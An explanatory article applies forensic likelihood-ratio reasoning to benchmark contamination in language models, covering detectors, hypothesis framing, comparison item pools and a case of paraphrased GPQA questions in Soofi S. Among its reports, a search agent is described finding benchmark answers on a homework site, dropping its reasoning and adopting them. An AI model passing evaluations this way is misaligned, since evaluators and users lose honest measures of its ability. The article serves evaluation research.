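# Forensic statistics for proving that a model saw benchmark items during training

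## Contamination, detector scores and likelihood ratios

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, each with an answer, that developers use to measure and compare language models. Benchmark contamination occurs when this material, exact or reworded, appears in a model's training data. A benchmark score is informative only if the model works out the answers, but a model that saw an item in training may recall the answer instead. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so they rely on indirect signs, such as the model giving the text of a question an unusually high probability or reproducing an answer word for word. Forensic statistics, the methods courts rely on to weigh DNA, glass and fibre evidence, can be used to express how strong this evidence is.

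### How benchmark items reach training data

Benchmark items can enter a language model's training data during pretraining or post-training. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web crawls. Post-training then uses much smaller sets of questions, answers and tasks to shape how the model responds.

The web is the best-documented route of contamination. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index over 46 terabytes of text and looked up the test items of 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping 50-character strings and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the text. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus made for pretraining, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects) were dirty, as were 40.1% of the sampled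 passages from the reading test SQuAD. For 82.6% of the dirty items in that corpus, the question and its correct answer both appeared verbatim. Some items had originally come from the web, while others had spread through online quizzes and later benchmarks that reused them, or through blogs and papers that quoted one as an example.

New benchmarks start clean but become contaminated over time. Xu and colleagues found no contaminated items from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in the two older corpora they searched, but found 0.89% of its items contaminated in a crawl from early 2025 and 2.01% in the next crawl. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that even benchmarks with restricted access can leak indirectly, for instance when a developer trains one model on the output of another.

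Code repositories are a second route to contamination. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks based on real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects, and many model developers train on those projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human bug fix or verbatim details of the problem statement. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

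Post-training sets are smaller, but a leak there can include much of a benchmark. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what they train on. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, appeared verbatim in one of the post-training sets (the Olmo team has since fixed the error). Reworded copies were even more common. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one training example that posed essentially the same task in different words. Developers filter their data before training, but the usual filters look for shared strings of text. All the filters the group tried, applied together, removed 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

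*Measuring what Matters* (2025) observes that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the deliberate inclusion of benchmark items to climb a leaderboard as one of the common mechanisms of contamination.

### What exposure does to a score

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers contaminate a model on purpose. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models on corpora that contained anywhere from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the scores, and around 100 copies sent them to the ceiling. When the researchers then reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to those of the uncontaminated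 models. The gain was pure recall. (The largest model had 344 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, so the number of copies needed may not carry over.)

Rewording does not always remove the effect of exposure, though. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 artificial tasks, each with four options and a private fact that determines which option is right, and trained two versions of each of two models, with each task exposed in only one version. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and some of the gain survived both paraphrase and deeper restructuring of the task. This probably differs from the MATH result because a single short fact stays useful however the task is worded, while a long memorized solution may depend on its exact cue. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training Olmo 3 on half of the items of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised its accuracy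 by about 20 points on both halves, so a model's score can be inflated even on items it never saw.

Singh distinguishes between whether exposure happened and how much it changed the score. Detection addresses only whether it happened, so an evaluator can have strong evidence that a model saw an item without knowing whether the score changed by ten points or not at all.

### What an outside evaluator can observe

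An evaluator sees at least the text that a model generates. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one. Some commercial interfaces also return some of these probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes access by a number *m*, the number of most-probable tokens whose probabilities the vendor returns, which ranges from zero (text only) to the whole vocabulary.

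Token probabilities matter because they allow a direct measurement of how expected a given text is to the model. For a text *x* of *L* tokens, the usual measure is the average log-likelihood:

LL(x) = (1/L) × Σ log p(token *t* | the tokens before it)

A value nearer to zero means the text is more predictable to the model. Calculating it requires the probability of every token in the question, including those the model would not have chosen, so a short list of the top candidates will leave out some of the probabilities needed.

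This kind of access is becoming rarer for frontier models. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that proprietary interfaces typically restrict it, and scattered user reports are consistent with this. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user complains that these models no longer return log probabilities, although an older Gemini did. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them.

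Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so anyone with the hardware can compute every probability exactly. But these companies often withhold the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 points. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

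Where the training data is open, the evaluator should search it. An old, fast technique sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to the full training data of an earlier Olmo model, 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages, and traces a typical response in about four and a half seconds. A hit comes with the document that contains it, so a match for a long and distinctive question proves, without any statistics, that the question was in the training data.

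Searching the training corpus settles most questions, but an exact search misses reworded copies and turns up coincidental matches. For example, Xu and colleagues found the benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?" in a page of unrelated dialogue. To catch rewordings, Spiesberger and colleagues converted texts into numerical vectors that capture meaning, retrieved the nearest neighbours of each item and had another language model judge the pairs. That model missed 30.4% of one class of duplicates that the researchers had labelled by hand. Finding no match is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, even when the whole corpus can be searched.

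An evaluator usually has no training corpus to search. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had disclosed its training data. The evaluator must then infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on an item, which computer scientists call membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) posed the problem for simpler systems as deciding, by querying a model, whether a given record was in its training data. Their method relied on models often behaving differently on data they trained on. To learn what the difference looks like, they trained imitation models on data they controlled, so that they knew which records each had seen. An evaluator of a commercial language model can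 rarely do this and has to find comparison items of known status some other way.

### Scores and error rates

A detector is any procedure that turns a model's behaviour on an item or a benchmark into a score meant to reveal exposure. The average log-likelihood is about the simplest; others work from generated text alone. To get a yes-or-no answer, the evaluator picks a threshold and flags every item that scores above it. Two rates describe how well the flags work:

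- The true-positive rate is the share of seen items that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of unseen items that it flags as well.

Lowering the threshold can only raise the true-positive and false-positive rates, so neither is very informative without the other. For example, a detector that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%.

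Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to summarize a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random seen item scores higher than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. But the AUC describes the detector across all the items in a test, and an evaluator with one suspicious question needs to know how strong that question's score is as evidence that the model saw it during training.

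### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio answers that. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the item was seen than if it was not:

LR = P(evidence | seen) / P(evidence | unseen)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, since it would turn up equally often whether or not the model saw the benchmark items. A ratio above 1 supports exposure, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

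Suppose a detector flags 10% of seen items and 1% of unseen ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. The lack of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. This is only weak evidence that the item was unseen, because the detector misses nine in ten seen items.

A likelihood ratio is not yet a probability that the model saw the item. Getting there takes a starting point, the base rate or prior: the probability that the item was seen, judged before the detector's evidence is counted. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in odds, where a probability *p* becomes *p* / (1 − *p*):

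posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from dividing the equation P(seen | evidence) = P(evidence | seen) × P(seen) / P(evidence) by the corresponding equation for "unseen", which cancels P(evidence).

Counting gives the same result. If the model saw 100 of 1,000 items, the prior odds of exposure are 1 to 9. The detector flags 10 of the 100 seen items and 9 of the 900 unseen ones. Among the 19 flagged items, the odds of exposure are 10 to 9, which is the prior odds multiplied by 10, and the posterior probability is 53%. If the model had seen half of the items, the prior odds would have been 1 to 1, and the same flag would have given posterior odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, and the posteriors differ only because the prior odds do.

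That separation is the main reason to borrow from forensic science. A forensic examiner compares a trace, such as a fibre on a coat, with a suspected source without having seen how the trace got there. An evaluator who did not observe the training run is in the same position when comparing a model's behaviour with the suspected source, the benchmark item. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, has experts assess how much more probable their observations would be if one proposition were true rather than the other. The judge or jury then decides whether the proposition is likely to be true, using all the evidence in the case. Treating the expert's assessment as the probability that the proposition is true is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

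In a contamination dispute, the expert is whoever runs the detector. The decision-maker might be a benchmark's maintainer, a leaderboard's operator or a company choosing a model. These people can reasonably start from different base rates, because one may know that the developer filtered its training data for this benchmark, and another that the benchmark has been widely copied online. They can all use the expert's likelihood ratio. Often the expert is also the decision-maker, which makes it even more important to write down the likelihood ratio and the base rate separately.

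Forensic laboratories can use existing data on how common a DNA variant or a type of glass is, but evaluators of language models mostly have to build the equivalent datasets themselves. This weakens the analogy and causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator suspects that a model saw one of a public benchmark's 500 questions in training. The evaluator's detector has an AUC of 0.60, which is slightly better than guessing.

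Suppose that the scores of unseen questions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of seen questions follow the same curve shifted upwards by 0.36. The shift and the AUC then determine each other. The difference between a random seen score and a random unseen one has mean 0.36 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC, which is the probability that the seen score is higher, is Φ(0.36/√2) ≈ 0.60, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two curves share about 86% of their area. A threshold that flags 1% of unseen questions would flag only about 2.5% of seen ones.

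The suspect question scores above 99.9% of unseen questions, which puts it at 3.09 on this scale. Before running the detector, the evaluator put the probability that the model had seen this question at 2%, or prior odds of 1 to 49. The percentile means that one in a thousand unseen questions would score this high. The likelihood ratio also requires the fraction of seen questions that would score this high, which the percentile does not provide.

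## Stating the two hypotheses

The evaluator in the running example still needs the fraction of seen questions that would score as high as the suspect one. To measure it, the evaluator has to decide what counts as "seen". The model might have trained on the question word for word, on a German translation of it, or on a blog post that discusses the question without quoting it. The choice matters because these would probably affect the score by different amounts.

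The definition of "unseen" matters just as much, because it changes the likelihood ratio for the same flag. The earlier detector flags 10% of seen items and 1% of unseen ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose that the 1% comes from items unrelated to anything in the training data, and that the detector flags 5% of unseen items when the model trained on their source, such as the textbook page behind a question. If the dispute is over whether the model saw the item or only its source, the ratio falls to 0.10 / 0.05 = 2. If half of the unseen items have a source in the training data, the detector flags 3% of unseen items overall, and the ratio is about 3.3.

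Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, remind experts to state both hypotheses, which forensic scientists call propositions, whenever they give a likelihood ratio. The two must be mutually exclusive. They need not cover every possibility, which would be neither feasible nor useful, but they must not leave out one that matters to the case. If new information makes either hypothesis irrelevant, the expert must redo the evaluation.

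An evaluator who cannot find out what a model trained on is like a forensic expert whose suspect answers "no comment". The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts in that position to write a stand-in for the missing defence, say that the suspect did not provide it, and offer to revisit the evaluation if the suspect gives an account. The Regulator also warns that a simple negation, which here would be "the model did not see the item", may tend to maximise the likelihood ratio. As the textbook example shows, this can happen because a simple negation doesn't specify which unseen items to compare against, and the easiest ones to find may have no connection to the training data, which makes the flag look rarer than it should.

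### The forensic levels of issue

An expert also has to decide what kind of question the hypotheses address. The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes four levels:

- **Sub-source:** whose DNA is this, leaving open whether it came from blood, skin or something else? (This level applies only to DNA.)
- **Source:** did a trace, such as a bloodstain or a glass fragment, come from a particular person or object?
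- **Activity:** what did someone do, for example hit the victim?
- **Offence:** did someone commit a crime, including any intent that the crime requires?

A hypothetical stabbing in *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* shows the difference between two of these levels, source and activity. A person's DNA is on the knife handle. One side says this person stabbed the victim, and the other says they shook hands with the attacker, who then picked up the knife. Both sides agree whose DNA it is, so even a very large likelihood ratio for the DNA's source doesn't help determine who used the knife. According to *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities*, experts need little more than the rarity of the DNA profile to address questions of source, but questions of activity also require other data, such as how much DNA tends to be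 present on objects anyway.

The two hypotheses in a pair must also be at the same level, so that both are answers to the same question. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* pairs "the defendant hit the victim" with "the defendant did not hit the victim", and "the blood came from the defendant" with "the blood came from someone unrelated to the defendant".

In practice, laboratories often set the level of their propositions by what their software calculates. *The Importance of Critically Examining the Level of Propositions* describes scientists who use whatever software their workplace has, and most of the common packages calculate sub-source likelihood ratios whether or not the origin of the DNA is in dispute. Evaluators can make the same mistake with contamination detectors. A detector based on token probabilities measures how predictable an exact wording is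 to the model, but the evaluator may want to know whether the benchmark score is inflated, or whether the developer cheated.

### A ladder for benchmarks

The forensic levels can be adapted to benchmarks, but the match is loose, particularly at the lowest levels.

| Rung | Closest forensic level | Hypothesis | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Sub-source | This exact text was in the training data | Exact search of the data; token probabilities |
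| Item | Source | Some version of the item was in the training data, exact, reworded or translated | Search by meaning; tests that use several wordings |
| Effect | Activity | Exposure raised the model's score | Scores of models trained with and without the item |
| Intent | Offence | The developer meant the model to train on the item | Records of how the developer built the data |

Evidence for the text hypothesis does support the item hypothesis, because an exact copy is one version of the item. But evidence against the text hypothesis says little about the item. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, gave four small open-weight models extra training on Arabic translations of test questions from MMLU, then tested them on the English originals. Accuracy rose in all four, from 57.7% to 69.0% in the largest gain and from 55.3% to 58.1% in the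 smallest. They also ran Min-K%++, a detector based on token probabilities, on the English text. Its AUC lay between 0.33 and 0.44, worse than guessing. An evaluator who relied on this detector would have found no sign of exposure in models that had trained on every question in translation. (Some of the gain may be practice with the multiple-choice format, since one model started below the 25% that guessing would give.)

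Showing that a model saw a benchmark item during training does not show that the model's score rose as a result. When Schaeffer and colleagues included a few copies of a test set in the training data of small models, the models' scores barely changed.

A model's output can reveal even less about intent, because the same training file has the same effect on the model whether an engineer added it to win a leaderboard or a crawler picked it up by accident. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts not to resolve questions of dishonesty or recklessness, and adds that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers". This advice seems right for evaluators too, unless they have the developer's records.

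### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

A case from July 2026 shows how the rungs differ when the training data is open. A German research consortium released Soofi S, a language model for German and English, and published much of its training data. One dataset, QA-base, was supposed to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. It made up about 0.05% of the data pool for the later part of pretraining. Outsiders examined it and found that it also contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, including the Diamond subset, in English and in machine-translated German.

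The consortium confirmed this in a revision of its technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). GPQA has no training questions, but its publishers released the test set as one file group, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it treated the test questions as training questions.

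This establishes the item hypothesis, that versions of GPQA questions were in the training data, without any statistics. It doesn't establish the text hypothesis, because QA-base contained rewordings, and the original wording may or may not have been elsewhere in the 27 trillion tokens.

The effect on the score is much less clear. Droste and colleagues report that the model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during the later stage of training, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. Scores also rose during that stage by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and by 9.0 on the science and technology part of MMLU, so the consortium's routine monitoring showed nothing odd. Most of the 11-point GPQA gain may have come from real improvement, or the paraphrases may have supplied a good part of it. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*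 (2026) notes that the model at first appeared to beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on this benchmark. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect either, because the two models trained on different data throughout. According to The Decoder, a consortium partner later confirmed the model's results with test data that it had withheld. This is evidence about the model's overall ability, but it doesn't show how much the paraphrases added to the GPQA score.

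The consortium's explanation that the contamination was accidental fits the facts well. The same labelling error brought in test questions from three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, none of which the consortium used to evaluate its model. An accident would produce that pattern, but a developer trying to inflate its published scores would have had little reason to include those questions. This evidence comes from the data pipeline and the technical report, and could not have come from testing the model's behaviour.

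The consortium removed GPQA from its results and released a corrected dataset. It now checks each benchmark's training questions against the original publication, which addresses the cause. It also searches its training data for runs of words shared with its test questions, though such filters tend to miss paraphrases and translations.

### The same training set with and without the item

To find out how much the paraphrases added, the consortium would have to retrain Soofi S on the same data minus the GPQA questions. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) also uses this kind of comparison to define the hypotheses for detection.

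They start from the observation that "the item was not in the training set" is vague. It could refer to every possible training set that lacks the item, including sets that contain a near copy and absurd ones with 2¹⁰⁰ examples. Nobody could say how probable a detector score is across all of those. So they imagine that the developer has collected a dataset *D* that contains the item *x*, and then flips a coin. On one side the developer removes *x*, and on the other *x* stays:

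D₀ = D without x

D₁ = D, with x included

The unseen hypothesis is that the model trained on D₀, and the seen hypothesis is that it trained on D₁. The coin stands for the ordinary ways in which a text can drop out of a dataset, such as a crawler error or a copyright filter. The likelihood ratio for a detector score is then

LR = P(score | trained on D₁) / P(score | trained on D₀)

These probabilities describe what would happen over many training runs, since chance makes each run produce a slightly different model. A detector's true-positive and false-positive rates are therefore also rates over training runs. The fair coin in the thought experiment only defines the two worlds. It doesn't set the base rate at 50%, so the evaluator in the running example can still put the probability of exposure at 2%.

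The two datasets are identical except for *x*. Anything else that might help the model predict the item, such as a textbook page or a forum discussion, is in both, so it does not raise the ratio.

Zhang and colleagues allow *x* to be one text or a whole collection, so an evaluator can choose which hypothesis to test by choosing what to remove. For the text hypothesis, *x* is the exact wording, and a German translation stays in D₀. For the item hypothesis, *x* is every version of the item, so the translation is removed too. In the Soofi case, if the only GPQA material in the data was in QA-base, the unseen hypothesis is true when *x* means the exact wording but false when it means any version.

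Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably bound a detector's false-positive rate for such a model. The definition is still useful because it specifies what any substitute for retraining has to imitate.

### Harry Potter and the model that never read it

Zhang and colleagues also show how easily the unseen hypothesis can go wrong. Suppose J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the first book could equally well have been "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". (Leo and Osborne are about as common in Britain as Harry and Potter.) An investigator replaces every "Harry Potter" with "Leo Osborne" in a copy of the published text, then checks which version the model assigns the higher probability. This seems to be a perfect test because the name was random, so a model that never saw the book should assign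 both versions the same probability.

Even if the developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data, the model would very likely still assign a higher probability to the published text, because the web has many encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the model trained on the book.

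The comparison is flawed because publishing the book changed the rest of the web, which the model also trained on. A fair test would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne on every page that mentions him and in everything those pages influenced, then retrain the model. Swapping the name in one text is not enough. Zhang and colleagues see the same weakness in a lawsuit where authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence. A model could do this after reading only the books' Wikipedia pages.

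Benchmarks leave smaller traces, but the same problem arises. A well-known item may appear in papers that criticise it or in threads arguing about its answer. A page that restates the question contains a version of the item and belongs in *x*. If the page explains only the underlying idea, it belongs in D₀, and the model may give the item a high probability without having trained on any version of it.

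### Explanations for the second hypothesis

The second hypothesis should therefore name the innocent, or partly innocent, ways in which the evidence could have arisen. One of the most common is training on the public exams, textbooks and software projects from which benchmark authors take questions, which were online long before the benchmark. A model that can recite a bug fix from SWE-bench Verified, for instance, may have learned it from the original project without training on the benchmark's own files. The answer has leaked either way, and someone deciding whether to trust the score may not care how, but the recited fix is poor evidence that the developer trained on the benchmark itself.

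Near-duplicates are harder to classify. Rewordings of a benchmark item, like the GPQA paraphrases, count as versions of it, but other near-duplicates are written independently. For example, two people who each write a short Python exercise about reversing a string will produce almost the same question. The model's behaviour will rarely distinguish a reworded copy from an independent near-duplicate, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and the evaluator needs to decide in advance which hypothesis includes the independent ones. Including them in the second reserves "contamination" for material that comes from the benchmark, but the first makes more sense if the only concern is whether the score reflects reasoning.

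Some items are predictable even to a model that has never seen them. Any competent model will continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", an example that Zhang and colleagues use, and will give a high probability to a question made of stock phrases. We would also expect a model to get an easy, short-answer question right without having seen it. The second hypothesis should therefore describe an unseen item that is as formulaic and as easy as the suspect one.

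The model may also find the answer during the test itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search the web while they work on a question. One of these, Tongyi Deep Research, retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions they tested from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. On a question from another medical benchmark, it found the question and answer on a homework-help site, dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer. Google's commercial system, Gemini Deep Research, visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, assuming the questions they compared were about equally difficult.

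A correct or even word-for-word answer from a searching agent is weak evidence that the model saw the item during training, because the agent may have found the answer online. To check for this, the evaluator can turn off the search tool or read the log of pages the agent visited. Token probabilities computed without web access don't have this problem.

The evaluator can combine several explanations into one second hypothesis, as in the textbook example, but must then state the weight of each. Hicks and colleagues call the result a Bayes factor, a ratio of weighted likelihoods. A separate ratio for each explanation is often clearer, and the Forensic Science Regulator allows more than one pair of hypotheses as long as each pair is mutually exclusive. A reader can then see, for example, that the evidence counts strongly against coincidence but hardly at all against a shared source.

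For the suspect question in the running example, the evaluator chooses the item rung and runs the detector without web access. The hypotheses are:

- **Seen:** the training data contained the question, word for word, reworded or translated.
- **Unseen:** the training data was the same except that it contained no such version. It may still have contained the public material behind the question, pages about its subject, and similar questions that other people wrote independently.

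The 2% base rate is the probability of the first hypothesis. The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to the second hypothesis only if the unseen questions used to calculate it had similar material in the training data and were about as predictable as the suspect question.

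## Choosing comparison items known to be unseen

The one-in-a-thousand figure for the suspect question depends on which unseen questions the evaluator compared it with. Forensic scientists have the same difficulty with every kind of trace, because a feature that is rare in one group may be common in another. They use the term "relevant population" for the people or objects that could have left the trace if the suspect did not.

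*Population Genetic Data for 23 STR Loci of the Pech Ethnic Group* (Zuniga, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports how common certain DNA variants are among the Pech, an indigenous people of about 6,000 in Honduras. At one marker, a single variant accounts for 74.5% of the copies. Everyone carries two copies, so about 56% of Pech people (0.745²) have the variant twice, and a match on it has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 (1 / 0.56). In a population where the variant made up 20% of copies, 4% of people would have it twice, and the same match would have a likelihood ratio of 25. An expert who used the second population's figures when the trace could only have come from a Pech person would overstate the evidence about 14-fold.

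Choosing the population takes judgement. For a shoe print, an expert could use a manufacturer's sales figures or a collection of prints from people in custody. *A Bayesian network approach to evaluating footwear evidence* favours the custody collection because it reflects what offenders wear. In *Choice of population database for forensic DNA profile analysis*, Steele and Balding (2014) point out that the world's population can be divided in endless ways, so no choice is exactly right. Ideally, an expert would average the evidence over every ancestry the true source might have, weighted by plausibility. Steele and Balding object to the common practice of trying several databases and reporting the result that most favours the defendant. That result may not help the court if it comes from a Vietnamese database and few Vietnamese people live near the crime scene.

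Both halves of the likelihood ratio must also use the same assumptions about the population. Brümmer and de Villiers (2014), in *What is the ‘relevant population’ in Bayesian forensic inference?*, call a ratio meaningless if the prosecution's half is based on one set of assumed background facts and the defence's half on another.

The rarity of a detector score depends on the population of items it is compared with. Suppose the suspect question is a short, formulaic item about anatomy and the unseen questions are long physics problems. The anatomy question might score above 99.9% of the physics problems even if the model never saw it. *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios* (Morrison, 2025) makes the general point that a likelihood ratio must reflect how typical a feature is of the relevant population, as well as how similar two items are.

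The number of comparison items matters too. The Forensic Science Regulator tells laboratories to estimate DNA frequencies from unrelated people, with a minimum of 200 copies of a marker, two from each of 100 people. Comparison questions also need to be independent, so ten rewordings of one question count once. But a hundred questions would be far too few for the running example. Even with 1,000, "above 99.9%" would mean that exactly one unseen question scored higher, so the figure would depend on that question.

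### Classifiers that never query the model

For several years, researchers in membership inference tested their detectors on seen and unseen items that came from different populations. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how much this mattered by building "blind" classifiers for eight published test sets. These classifiers use the text of an item but never query the model. Some only extracted dates. Others checked which words appeared, ignoring their order, or searched for short strings much more common among the seen items. So that the word-based classifiers could not score well by memorising the answers, Das and colleagues trained them on 80% of the items and tested them on the rest.

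A blind classifier can't measure exposure, so it can only succeed if the two pools of text differ. On all eight test sets, it beat the best published detector:

| Test set | Seen items | Unseen items | Measure | Best detector | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 on | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
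| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Older Wikipedia articles | Newer articles | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Research papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
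| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Same | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions | Captions translated into English | Same | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Old books, online before February 2019 | Old books, online later | Same | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the margins are tiny, but even a tie would have been damaging, because the detector's score could then have come entirely from the text. On WikiMIA, a flag from the blind classifier has a likelihood ratio of about 0.947 / 0.05, or 19. An evaluator who reported that number as evidence that a model trained on a page would be using evidence about when the page was written.

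These results show that the test sets could not provide evidence that the detectors worked, though they may have. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied similar checks to newer test sets for text and images and found severe differences between the pools in most of them.

### Sources of unseen questions

Questions written after a model's training cut-off are the easiest unseen questions to find, but they differ from older questions in date and topic. In WikiMIA, the dates mentioned in a page were enough to identify 52.3% of the seen pages at a 5% false-positive rate. Choosing seen and unseen items that are closer in date reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them. Research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a term from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

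Zhang and colleagues note that a narrow window also makes the comparison fair only for questions published just before the cut-off, which the model is less likely to have memorised. The developer may have last crawled the source a year earlier, and other sites have had little time to copy a new question. The cut-off date may also be wrong, since developers such as OpenAI acknowledge using some data from after the official date.

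Another option is a different split of the same benchmark. A public training split is unsuitable because developers are free to train on it, as the Soofi S consortium intended to do. A test split that the benchmark's creators kept private is better, but they may have reserved their harder or more carefully checked questions for it.

Even a random split can go wrong if the two parts are cleaned differently. Das and colleagues recommended the Pile, a public training corpus with an official validation split, as a solution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* why that split is also flawed. Some models were trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed only from the training part. Other researchers then removed validation texts that overlapped with the training part, but this still treats the two parts differently. If a document appears only twice, one copy is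 removed when both are in the training part, but both are kept when they are in the validation part. On some of the resulting splits, a classifier that only counted words could tell the two parts apart with an AUC of 0.86. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it avoids this problem.

Unpublished drafts of a question are unseen, but they tend to be less polished than the final version. Sibling questions, which the same authors wrote at the same time but didn't publish, are a closer match, especially if the published ones were picked at random. Both share the weakness of the "Leo Osborne" test for Harry Potter. The published question may have prompted forum threads and blog posts that the model trained on, while a withheld sibling prompted none. Under the unseen hypothesis in the running example, the model may still have trained on pages about the question's subject,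 so siblings may score lower than the suspect question would have scored unseen. This makes the suspect question's actual score look rarer than it is. For an obscure question, the difference is probably small.

The weakest option, for an evaluator with no sibling items, is to have a language model rewrite the suspect question and treat the rewrites as unseen. If the tested model trained on the original, it may score higher on the rewrites too, and a rewrite counts as a version of the item under the item hypothesis. Machine-written text also differs from human text in ways that are easy to miss. The unseen captions in LAION-MI were machine-translated into English, and Das and colleagues found that some of the human captions contained Cyrillic letters and non-breaking spaces that the translation program rarely or never produced. Old books from Project Gutenberg had a similar problem, because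 the site changed its links from ".htm" to ".html" after the seen books were collected but before the unseen ones were.

The cleanest unseen items come from the training data of models whose developers publish that data, its order and several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Because developers shuffle the data before training, Wang and colleagues treat text from before a checkpoint as seen and text from after it as unseen, then run the detector on that checkpoint. They used Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, at step 97,000, and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model at step 400,000. Both points fall within the first pass through the data, so neither model had yet been trained on the later text. Four kinds of text-only classifier had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 at separating the seen text from the unseen text, about what guessing would give.

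Related methods also depend on open data. In *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and Koyejo (2025) sampled seen and unseen documents evenly, removed duplicates within and across the pools, and tested for remaining statistical differences. Das and colleagues suggest using models trained on a random sample of a larger web crawl. The rest of the crawl can then serve as the unseen pool, provided that the evaluator filters it exactly as the developer filtered the training text.

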